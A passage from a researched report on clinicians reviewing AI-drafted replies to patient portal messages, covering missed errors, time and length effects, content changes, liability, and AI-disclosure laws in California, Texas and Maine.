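| Figures from the studies | 9,700 | 7.1% | 33% | about 460 |
| Error rate halves, clinicians stop checking | 9,700 | 3.55% | 0% | about 340 |
| The same, but clinicians use 60% of drafts | 30,000 | 3.55% | 0% | about 1,070 |
| Original drafts, very good review | 9,700 | 7.1% | 88% | about 80 |
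| Error rate halves, very good review slips to 33% | 9,700 | 3.55% | 33% | about 230 |

If clinicians catch only a third of errors and then stop checking altogether, the number of missed errors would rise by half, but a model that made half as many mistakes would more than make up for it. Less careful checking does more harm where review works well. If detection fell from 88% to 33%, more than five times as many errors would be missed with the same model. Even with a model that made half as many mistakes, patients would receive nearly three times as many bad replies as before.

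Clinicians also use AI drafts more when the drafts are better. In the third row, each AI-drafted reply is less likely to contain a dangerous error than in the first, but the total number of patients affected more than doubles. A hospital that tracks only draft quality would see an improvement and miss that increase.

Software can also get worse after people have come to trust it, for instance when an update goes wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its suggestions were 90% correct in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and always wrong in the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell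 from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that clinicians working through an inbox would notice if drafts gradually got worse over hundreds of messages, particularly if each clinician saw only a few bad ones. But it tested an extreme case, in which the AI was always wrong about a yes-or-no question, and interpreting a heart sound is different from reading a written draft.

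### Would doctors do better without the draft?

Doctors also make mistakes when they write replies themselves. They forget to mention a side effect or misread a question at the end of a long day, and nobody counts those errors as failures of oversight. Reviewers do miss errors in AI drafts, but this alone does not mean that the drafts make patients less safe.

A fair comparison would randomly assign the same messages to doctors with AI drafts and doctors without them. Both groups would have the patient's record and a normal workload. Assessors who didn't know which replies had involved AI would check them for harmful errors. They should also assess the unedited drafts, because otherwise a good result might only mean that the drafts had few errors to begin with.

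Sharma and colleagues came fairly close to testing this. Nine surgeons produced three answers to each of 144 questions: one from scratch, one by editing an AI draft, and one by telling the AI how to change the draft. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts and five of those the AI had revised on instruction. Editing was also faster, averaging 28 seconds per answer against 52 for writing from scratch.

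So the drafts seem to have made the answers safer, but it's less clear that the surgeons' review did. Surgeons made no changes to more than three quarters of the drafts they could edit directly, and the study didn't rate the original drafts separately. Some corrections were important, as when a surgeon changed a draft that wrongly told patients no needle goes into the eye. But these were common questions about one operation, with no individual patient's history to check, and a general-purpose model should do best on questions like these. The answers surgeons wrote from scratch were also only about a quarter as long as those based on drafts, and the raters may have marked some down for leaving things out.

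Other comparisons had broadly similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one in which 13 retina specialists compared answers to 21 questions. Answers by an expert working with GPT-4 had the best overall quality, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the experts on safety. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

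These results partly answer the objection about unaided doctors, since a doctor with a good AI can make fewer errors than a doctor alone while still accepting some of the AI's mistakes. But none of the studies measured harm to patients from live portal messages, and in the heart-sound experiment, a bad AI made participants less accurate. Participants who first classified the recordings by themselves kept about the same unaided accuracy throughout, but did worse after seeing the AI's suggestions.

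### Aids for the reviewer

The most obvious aid is to show the doctor where the AI got its information. Physicians in the dermatology study could see the sources behind each answer, which helped them when the AI was right. Those who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But the sources hurt their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did.

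The numbers are small, and the misleading sources may have been attached to the harder questions. Still, Chanda and colleagues identify a real risk for portal messages. A link from the ibuprofen draft to the patient's medication list would let the doctor confirm that warfarin isn't on the list. She wouldn't learn from it that another hospital had prescribed warfarin, and the link might make her less inclined to ask.

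Doctors could also be required to reach their own view before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tried this with half their participants, and it didn't help. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. The method also suits portal messages poorly, because a doctor who works out her own answer first has already done most of the work that the draft should save.

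Software could check the drafts before the doctor does. The Stanford checker compares each draft with up to five past exchanges in which clinicians answered similar messages. In the 100 drafts that a physician also reviewed, it found 59 of the 102 specific errors that the physician had identified, up from 30 without the past exchanges. It also reported 75 errors that the physician had not. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore an alarm that is wrong more often than it's right. The checker was particularly bad at noticing breaches of local procedures. A newer model would probably do better on clinical reasoning, but many of these procedures aren't written down, so it still couldn't check drafts against them.

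Flags could mark the passages where the model's uncertainty is highest. Schlicker and colleagues recommend signals of uncertainty for medical AI in general, but they didn't test them. Emory's rows of asterisks do something similar for missing information. Flags would help most with doubtful statements and least with omissions, which leave no text to mark. They might also reassure doctors about everything unflagged, much as the sources did in the dermatology study.

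Hospitals could also occasionally plant a draft with a deliberate mistake in a clinician's queue, with software that stops it from going out if she approves it. Biro's simulation used a similar method, but doing this in live use would let the hospital measure its actual detection rate, which is now mostly a guess in the formula. Clinicians who expected a test might also read more carefully. The tests would waste some time, and some doctors might resent them if they felt their employer was trying to trick them. The hospital would have to plant omissions as well as wrong doses, or it would train people to look for the errors they already find.

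None of these aids gives the reviewer more time. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal that hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear and limited roles in overseeing AI, with training and continued monitoring, because rushed care leaves little room for the oversight that current rules assume. For portal messages, a clinician might ask only how urgent the patient's problem is and whether the draft's advice is safe with everything the patient takes. Both the blood clot and the ketoacidosis would have come up under the first question. The hospital and the vendor, who can see thousands of drafts at once, would then be responsible for checking the drafting software for a general decline.

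## How do AI drafts change the way doctors write to patients?

Doctors who have access to AI drafts send longer replies and spend more time reading before they start writing. When they use a draft, they seem to keep its pleasantries more readily than its medical advice. Researchers have measured reading time and reply length fairly well in live use, but how worries about liability affect the wording is still mostly conjecture.

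### Time and length in live use

In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care physicians at UC San Diego volunteered to try Epic's drafting tool. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) gave 25 randomly chosen volunteers access immediately and the other 27 access three weeks later, as they report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who had not volunteered, worked without the tool. The researchers used the record system's time stamps to examine 10,679 replies.

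Physicians with access to AI drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time writing, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who got the tool first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Their median reply grew from 214 characters to 304 in the first three weeks, then fell to 276 in the next three. These figures include replies written from scratch, so replies based on drafts probably grew by more than the average.

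Physicians have to read the AI draft as well as the patient's message, and five seconds isn't long enough to read a draft. One draft in the paper is 103 words long, which would take most people about 25 seconds to read attentively. Many physicians may have skimmed or ignored the drafts. Others may have read them properly only after clicking to start the reply, and the researchers counted that time as writing.

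Stanford ran a larger but simpler trial in the same summer, without a comparison group. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared 162 clinicians' work over the five weeks before they had the tool and five weeks with it. On average, clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. In primary care, pharmacists used it for 44% and physicians and advanced practitioners for 15%. Neither reading time nor writing time changed significantly.

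Yet the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the trial rated their task load lower afterwards, at 47 out of 100 compared with 61. Their average work exhaustion score also fell, from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale that runs to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. One clinician said the tool helped with the "translation" of medical understanding into language for patients, which the clinician hadn't noticed doing before.

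That explanation is plausible, but the average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in the five weeks, which seems too few to reduce anyone's workload by so much. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have improved because the tool was new or because the clinicians knew researchers were watching. The clinicians' sense of time was also unreliable. Twelve of their 13 written comments about time were positive, although the time stamps showed no saving.

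Both trials were short and took place in GPT-4's first months in hospitals, so their results are early. Later work has found heavier use but still no clear time savings. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in a hospital that works in a language other than English started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who used more than a tenth of the draft kept most of it and wrote faster, but longer reading beforehand cancelled out the time saved.

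Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports that the overall wait between a patient's message and the reply rose after a health system adopted an AI drafting tool. This appears to be the Columbia deployment, where clinicians replied faster when they used a draft. Both can be true if clinicians use drafts for easy questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway, and leave the difficult ones for later.

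### How much of a draft would a clinician keep?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) tried to estimate how much editing drafts need without showing them to busy clinicians. They collected about 146,000 portal conversations from a rural health system, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested the drafts on 700 messages. For 300 of these, they compared the draft with the reply a clinician had actually sent. Nurses and other primary care clinicians wrote the other 400 replies for the study.

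The comparison works sentence by sentence. A second AI model takes each sentence in the clinician's reply and looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds one, that is a match. If it doesn't, the clinician would have to add the sentence. Whatever remains of the draft at the end is text that the clinician would have to delete. The score combines the three counts:

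score = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a draft has eight sentences and the clinician wants to send four, two of which are already in the draft. She would add two sentences and delete six, so the score would be 4 / (4 + 2 + 6), or 0.33. A perfect draft would score 1. Seegmiller and colleagues treat the score as the share of editing work that the draft saves. This assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one. That probably makes long drafts look worse than they are, although the clinician must still read a sentence before deleting it.

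Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored highest, at 0.26, when given a prompt that explained the elements of a good reply. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24. The model's draft was therefore about as close to what a given clinician wanted as a colleague's reply would have been.

This makes the low scores harder to interpret. Two good doctors can answer the same question in different words and with different advice, and the measure counts the difference as editing. Newer models might score higher, but they would have to learn each doctor's habits to score much better than a colleague would, as Seegmiller and colleagues recommend.

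The study did not measure whether drafts save doctors time. According to Dartmouth, Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the doctor has to edit less than 30% of the content. Even the best drafts need far more editing than that. But he also says physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

### Fewer questions, more opinions

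The drafts differed from clinicians' replies in content. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how often each kind of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts by three small open models given only minimal instructions.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medications | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
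| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% |

In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

For a doctor who is accountable for the reply, a shift from asking questions to giving assessments matters more than any change in tone. Asking a question keeps the diagnosis open and commits her to very little, but if she approves an assessment, she may have to defend a medical opinion she would not have offered unprompted.

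The gap is probably smaller in practice than in the table. Hospitals use stronger models than these three, and a prompt that described the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%. The researchers also asked the clinicians who wrote replies for the study to imagine unlimited time and gave them a separate box for each kind of content, so the clinicians probably asked more questions and expressed more sympathy than they would on a working day. Many of them were nurses, who may leave diagnosis and treatment to a doctor.

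Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians edit AI-generated messages and how long the edits take. Xi (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because there were so many of them. A vendor could probably remove much of the scheduling work by giving the model access to the clinic's calendar. A hospital should be wary of treating the time spent on clinical interpretation as waste, because that is where a doctor's attention does the most good.

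### Length, warmth and reading level

AI drafts differ most consistently from doctors' own writing in length, as the Boston experiment with cancer questions showed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison using 50 messages from unhappy patients, in which GPT-3.5's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians'. The researchers who made the comparison thought the drafts could serve as starting points but might also inflame an emotional exchange.

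A Stanford clinician said a draft reply to a refill request was "almost a whole letter", when the clinician would normally have typed one short sentence to say yes. Eight of the 11 comments about length in that trial were negative. Patients may value length only when it comes from the doctor. The review cites a survey of 30 laypeople in which longer replies from clinicians were associated with higher satisfaction, while the length of the AI's replies made no difference.

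Doctors disagree about the warm tone of AI drafts. One physician at UC San Diego liked the empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it", while another found the drafts "too nice and wordy". At Stanford, tone drew more comments than any other subject, with 14 negative and 10 positive. Some of this disagreement must be personal taste, since a doctor who writes in short, dry sentences will be less comfortable signing three lines of sympathy than one who would have written them anyway.

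Clinicians in blind comparisons usually rate AI replies as more empathetic than doctors' replies. In the review's dermatology study, however, seven dermatology physicians and three non-physicians mostly preferred the physicians' replies, which also scored higher for empathy, though the AI was GPT-3.5.

The evidence on reading level is mixed, and much of the variation seems to depend on how the prompt is written. The review reports that AI drafts in one live system used more complex language than clinicians did, which could be a problem for patients who read poorly, even if the message is kind. But in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, 49 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania rated GPT-3.5's replies as slightly more readable than real doctors' replies. The researchers had told the model to keep its replies short, preferably under 150 characters, and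 had designed their prompts to copy patients' plain wording.

### The pleasantries stay, the advice changes

Tai-Seale and colleagues print several AI drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. In one exchange, a patient had written that their knee was better and their elbow hurt.

| Subject | AI draft (103 words) | Physician's reply (59 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | "I'm glad to hear that your knee pain has improved on its own" | The same sentence |
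| Elbow | An x-ray or physical therapy may be necessary; decide at the appointment | An x-ray is unlikely to show much without a fall or blow; examine the elbow first |
| Test results | None yet; they will appear in MyChart | Left out |
| Closing | Book another appointment for any other concerns | Left out |

The physician kept the draft's sympathetic wording but replaced its medical advice. The new advice is more definite than the draft's because it gives the patient a reason not to expect an x-ray.

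Another physician kept a draft's holiday greetings, its congratulations on the patient's weight loss and its wishes for a safe trip to Thailand. The draft said the doctor could prescribe a higher dose. She replaced this with her worry that the dose was rather high and asked what the patient thought. The draft also said the doctor would check the patient's records for any tests due, but she wrote that she had already looked and thought none were needed.

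Those last two edits involve promises, which a study of tone would miss. A draft in the first person can commit the doctor to future acts, such as writing a prescription or reviewing a record. If she approves the text and then forgets the promise, the patient may wait for something that nobody is doing. This error is easy to overlook because the sentence contains no false medical claim.

Three examples can't show how often physicians edit this way, and the researchers may have picked them because they were instructive. But they suggest that how much text a doctor changes is a poor guide to how carefully she checked the draft. In the weight-loss exchange, the physician kept most of the words but rethought the most important decision.

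One of the San Diego physicians used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because with less familiar patients the physician "did not need to provide as customized of a message". This saves effort, but it means the doctor may rely on the draft most when she knows the patient least and has no memory of the patient to check it against.

Several physicians want drafts that imitate their own style, and Seegmiller and colleagues think adapting drafts to each doctor would reduce editing. It probably would, but it would also remove one of the prompts to read closely, since a doctor who stops at a sentence that sounds wrong may not stop at one written in her own voice.

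### Does fear of liability change the wording?

A doctor who worries about a lawsuit might qualify a diagnosis, add a list of warnings or tell the patient to make an appointment. Portal messages give her some reason to worry because, unlike most telephone calls, they leave a permanent written record. Guo and colleagues list liability among the concerns providers have raised about portal messaging. But none of the trials above compared each doctor's level of worry about liability with what the doctor wrote, so they can't show whether the worry changes the reply.

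Advice to book a visit may seem the most likely thing for a doctor worried about lawsuits to add to a message. One San Diego physician complained that the AI drafts "ultimately always recommended scheduling an appointment", although many patients at that clinic had several illnesses and needed help urgently. Another welcomed such advice because doctors sometimes feel pressure to deal with everything through MyChart. Neither mentioned lawsuits, and both were describing what the software wrote, so their comments are weak evidence of what a worried doctor would add.

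The advice can also have causes unrelated to the doctor's fears, and a reader can't tell from the wording which cause produced it. The Pennsylvania researchers told their model to direct patients to the office if necessary, and to ask them to come in when a problem was very urgent or needed an examination. Seegmiller and colleagues suspect that models offer so many assessments and plans because of their general training to be safe and helpful. When a model lacks the full record, suggesting a visit is also sensible, and a careful doctor would do the same.

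In the Boston experiment, however, AI drafts were less likely to recommend a visit than the replies doctors wrote themselves. Both findings may hold if the drafts tend to suggest a routine appointment whether the patient has a sore elbow or a symptom that needs attention today. But the studies used different patients and different prompts, which alone could explain the difference.

In the Dartmouth study, AI drafts included advice on what to do if a patient's condition got worse slightly less often than clinicians' replies did. This suggests the drafts were not defensive, since defensive drafts would be full of such warnings. Emory had the opposite experience with a newer model and instructed it to leave out precautionary advice. Clinicians hardly agreed on when to include it. Some told the Dartmouth researchers that its benefit does not outweigh the burden on the patient, which is a clinical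 rather than a legal reason for brevity.

Disclaimers are the clearest example of added wording, though the hospital adds them rather than an anxious doctor. At UC San Diego, a default sentence told patients that the message was generated automatically and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Tai-Seale and colleagues say its purpose was transparency. But the sentence was in the draft before the physician had done anything, so a physician who sent the draft unchanged would falsely tell the patient they had edited it.

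Fear of liability could even make replies shorter, because doctors may later have to defend every medical statement in a draft, and deleting a statement is safer than checking it. This is conjecture too, but researchers could test it by giving doctors the same drafts and telling half of them that their employer will cover any liability claim. They could then count the warnings, appointments and deletions in each group.

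### An AI that rephrases and doesn't answer

The problems with opinions and promises that doctors take from drafts arise because the AI writes the answer. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that software could instead prompt the doctor to include a kind of content, such as a question about symptoms, and let her write it. A system called CLEAR goes further and puts the AI between patient and doctor as a kind of interpreter. Gong, Meng and colleagues (*In the Middle, Not on Top*, 2026) designed it for places where a doctor may see 40 to 80 patients a day, for five to seven minutes each.

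Suppose a patient leaves such a visit unsure about a change to her medication. At home, she asks CLEAR to restate the instructions in simpler terms, and it helps her write the questions she was too shy to ask. The doctor receives a short summary of what the patient doesn't understand and replies herself. The AI makes no medical decision and does not write as the doctor.

Gong and colleagues tried the system with eight providers and 20 patients, after earlier design work with six providers and 20 patients. Patients said they felt safer asking the AI about things that might seem too basic or repetitive, and came to the next exchange with clearer questions. Providers said they needed less preparation. Summaries also helped patients who saw several doctors, because they did not have to repeat their whole story each time. These findings are participants' impressions, reported in a short workshop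 paper. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not count errors in the summaries.

When AI only rephrases what a doctor has written, the same person writes and signs the medical advice, which fits the Irvine physicians' view of responsibility better than AI drafting does. But rephrasing can change the advice, for example if the doctor writes that a drug will probably help and the simpler version says that it will help. Gong and colleagues found that people valued the AI's consistency, but warn that it can make provisional information feel definite.

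They worry more about "narrative stabilization", in which people come to treat a summary as the authoritative record although it leaves out details or doubts. For example, the patient with the sore knee might write that she takes ibuprofen most days and "something for my blood" from another hospital, while the summary might include only her question about ibuprofen for knee pain. If the doctor answers that question, her reply makes the summary look complete. The next doctor to read both would see no mention of a blood thinner and have no reason to look for the original message. A fluent summary can lose a great deal, as when the rewrite in the San Diego demonstration turned decades of abuse into a difficult marriage.

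In that case, the doctor would be fully responsible for her words but would still have answered the wrong question. Gong and colleagues recommend that such systems make the AI's role clear, preserve uncertainty in the summaries and let patients control what the system shares and keeps. That control matters because a patient may tell an AI that seems unhurried things she never meant every later doctor to read. Keeping the original message next to the summary would also help, if a doctor with five minutes per patient has time to open it.

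## Should patients be told that an AI drafted the reply?

Most Americans want their doctors to tell them when AI is involved in their care, and a short notice on a reply seems to lower patient satisfaction only slightly. Hospitals disagree about whether to add a notice, and California's law on AI messages doesn't require one if a clinician has read the reply. There are good reasons to tell patients, but a notice doesn't make the advice safer and is unlikely to protect a clinician who approved a bad draft.

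### What hospitals tell patients now

UC San Diego Health has kept a notice on every AI-assisted reply saying that the message was drafted automatically and reviewed by a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that members of the hospital's AI committee debated whether this was necessary, since clinicians already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients. They chose to disclose partly because an AI-assisted reply can differ from a doctor's usual style, and a patient who noticed might doubt that it was authentic.

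Mount Sinai Medical Center uses the same Epic tool and doesn't tell patients that AI drafted a reply. Its chief information officer, quoted in TechTarget's *Health IT pros talk AI transparency in the patient experience*, points out that clinicians review every message and says they are "writing and sending their own note just as they would before". Another approach is a general web page, such as UI Health's *Automatically Generated Messages in MyChart*, but a patient can't learn from such a page which of her messages began as AI drafts.

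Health systems have no agreed national practice on telling patients that an AI drafted a reply. *That message from your doctor?* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that officials at several health systems admitted they didn't tell patients. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) said that hundreds of institutions had adopted the drafting tool without clear guidelines on disclosure, and asked professional organisations to write some. Hospital and technology leaders were still debating the question in September 2026, according to *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026).

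Many patients don't know whether AI is used in their care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. Providers telling them about it was extremely or very important to 72%. The survey didn't cover portal replies, but 80% wanted to know if AI was explaining their lab results, a common subject of such replies. Smaller majorities wanted to know about AI that orders refills (64%) or schedules appointments (56%).

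### The Duke experiment

People who say they want to be told when AI drafted a message may still like the message less when they are told. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in late 2023 with a volunteer panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Of the panel's 2,511 members, 1,455 took part. They read up to three imaginary exchanges, one a week: a request to resend a prescription, a question about nausea from an antibiotic, and a worried message about a mass on a lung scan.

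For each question, the researchers had one reply written by physicians and one written by GPT-3.5 that physicians had checked and barely changed. Some replies carried a notice that "Dr. T" had written the message without text generation software, some carried a notice that Dr. T had used such software to help create the message and had checked that it was accurate, and the rest had no notice. The researchers assigned texts and notices at random, so some notices were false. This let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of what people believed about it.

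Participants rated how satisfied they were, how useful the information was and how cared for they felt, each on a five-point scale. The table shows the average differences.

| Comparison | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Feeling cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text instead of physicians' text | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| AI notice instead of no notice | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| AI notice instead of human notice | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.19 |

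People preferred the AI's replies but liked any reply a little less when they thought AI had helped to write it. When the notice said AI was involved, 78% were satisfied, compared with 81% when there was no notice and 82% when the notice named a human. The researchers had expected people to mind AI less for a routine refill than for a possible tumour, but found no sign of this. By the average scores, an AI reply with a notice disclosing AI's role would still score about 0.2 points higher than a physician's reply with no notice.

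The preference for AI text is based on only three pairs of replies, which Cavalier and colleagues print in their supplement. The physicians' answer to the refill request was "Sure, will send it over now", while the AI's was about 70 words long, so participants may have been responding to length and effort. The result for the notices is more reliable because each notice appeared with all six texts.

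Ratings were about the same whether a message carried a notice that a human wrote it or no notice at all. Cavalier and colleagues think this may mean that people assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants about this. If they are right, a hospital that doesn't disclose that an AI drafted a reply leaves patients wrongly believing that a human wrote it.

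The experiment used only one AI notice, so it can't show whether a different wording would have hurt satisfaction less. In a follow-up survey, 893 of the participants ranked five wordings by how comfortable each made them with Dr. T's use of automated tools. The favourite, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The least popular was the only one to mention "artificial intelligence"; 9% put it first and 35% put it last. For the notice used in the experiment, 25% put it first and 27% put it last.

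Duke said it was adopting the favourite wording. But that wording implies that the doctor wrote the message, which isn't true when she sends a draft unchanged, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. Patients may be comfortable with this wording partly because it gives them so little information. A better notice would name the person who checked the reply, who may be a nurse, and state clearly that software wrote the first version.

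The participants were older and better educated than the panel members who didn't respond, and none of them was waiting for news about their own scan. Attitudes may also have become more negative since 2023. In an Ohio State University poll reported in HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026), 42% of Americans were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 47% expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors and 10% expected it to improve them. These polls were about AI in general, so they don't show that a notice on a message would do more damage now than it did at Duke.

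### California's law and its exemption

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 3030, which applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's health. It doesn't cover messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it among existing laws in August 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024).

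A message that the law covers must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human, such as a clinician or an employee of the clinic. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, and must stay on display throughout an online chat.

Neither is necessary if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The warfarin patient's doctor or a licensed nurse could therefore approve an AI draft about ibuprofen and send it without a disclaimer. If only an unlicensed assistant had read it, the message would need the disclaimer.

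The exemption was not originally in the bill. An earlier version, California Legislature's *CA AB3030*, required notices on responses that AI generated for providers to use with patients, a description that fits AI drafts well. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, lists the exemption among the recent amendments in its analysis of the June 2024 version.

The statute doesn't specify when the review must happen, so a clinic might argue that a doctor who reads an AI answer the morning after it was sent has "read and reviewed" it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), interprets the exemption as requiring review before the message is sent. That reading is more sensible, because the sender has to know before sending the message whether it needs a disclaimer.

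The exemption gives hospitals a good reason to keep a clinician in the process. If a nurse reads each draft, the clinic can leave out the warning at the top of the reply and the invitation to contact a person. Unreviewed replies must include both, and patients who accept the invitation will bring back some of the work the software was supposed to remove.

However, the law doesn't define what counts as a review. It sets no minimum time, and it doesn't require the clinician to open the patient's record or the clinic to keep proof that anyone read the draft. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians in Biro's simulation sent a flawed reply. In California, they could have done so without a notice if they had read the draft, however quickly, and their patients would have had no sign that they should question the advice.

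A regulator could demand the record system's time stamps, but these show only how long a draft was open. A better rule might exempt a clinic from the AI notice only if it regularly tested how many errors its reviewers caught. That would make the exemption harder to get, and some small practices would probably prefer to add the notice.

The exemption has one advantage for patients. If notices appear only on messages that no licensed clinician has read, a notice is a clear warning. Voluntary notices like San Diego's weaken that warning, because patients then see automation mentioned on both kinds of message and have to read the wording closely to tell them apart.

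### Texas and Maine

In the first half of 2026, states introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care, and 20 states enacted 29 of them, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Many concern chatbots or insurers, but laws in Texas and Maine could affect clinicians' replies to patients.

Texas's House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, does not exempt text that a clinician has reviewed. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law that contains it, requires a disclosure if a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". But the provider must disclose that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, and a patient who gets a reviewed reply is arguably interacting with a clinician. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording clunky and expects the authorities to read it broadly. Texas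 Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty more narrowly, as applying when the patient interacts with AI.

Even if the Texas law is read broadly, a Texas patient may learn less than a Californian who gets a disclaimer. California requires disclaimers on fewer messages, but each one appears in the message itself. A Texas provider must disclose the use of AI by the date of the first service, except in an emergency, and can do so through a link to a web page. A sentence in the forms for new patients might be enough, and a patient who read it wouldn't know months later whether AI had drafted a particular reply.

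A second Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. Pierce, in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, interprets diagnostic use to include any recommendation on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's records. On that reading, the law could cover a draft that uses the medication list to advise on ibuprofen, but probably not one that confirms a refill. Neither law explains how to tell patients, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, so physicians have to devise their own procedures.

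Maine restricts the use of AI itself in mental health care. An April 2026 law allows licensed mental health professionals to use AI for administrative work and limited supplementary purposes but not for therapeutic communications, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A therapist could presumably let AI draft a message about an appointment, but not a reply to a patient who writes that she feels worse.

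### What a notice could do for patients

The simplest argument for telling patients is honesty. A reply under a doctor's name implies that the doctor chose the words, and some patients will believe that any kindness in it came from her. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen the existing power imbalance between patients and clinicians. They don't think a small drop in patient satisfaction outweighs these reasons for disclosure.

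Mount Sinai argues that a doctor who approves an AI draft adopts the words as her own. People accept this for form letters and don't expect to be told that a template was used. But someone at the clinic has usually checked a template before anyone uses it, while each AI draft is new. The argument is convincing when the doctor has rewritten most of the draft, but much less so when she approved it unchanged.

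Another argument rests on informed consent, the duty to give patients the information they need to decide about their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) describes a framework by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues, who note that doctors don't usually tell patients about older aids, such as software that reads electrocardiograms, even though these affect treatment. But the legal test is whether information is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service, and in surveys 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI.

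In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists mostly favoured telling patients when AI is used, including in portal messages, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add to the paperwork. A bioinformatician in one focus group asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. That comparison works as an argument against asking permission for every tool, but less well against telling patients that AI drafted a reply, because patients assume they know who is writing to them and make no such assumption about sutures.

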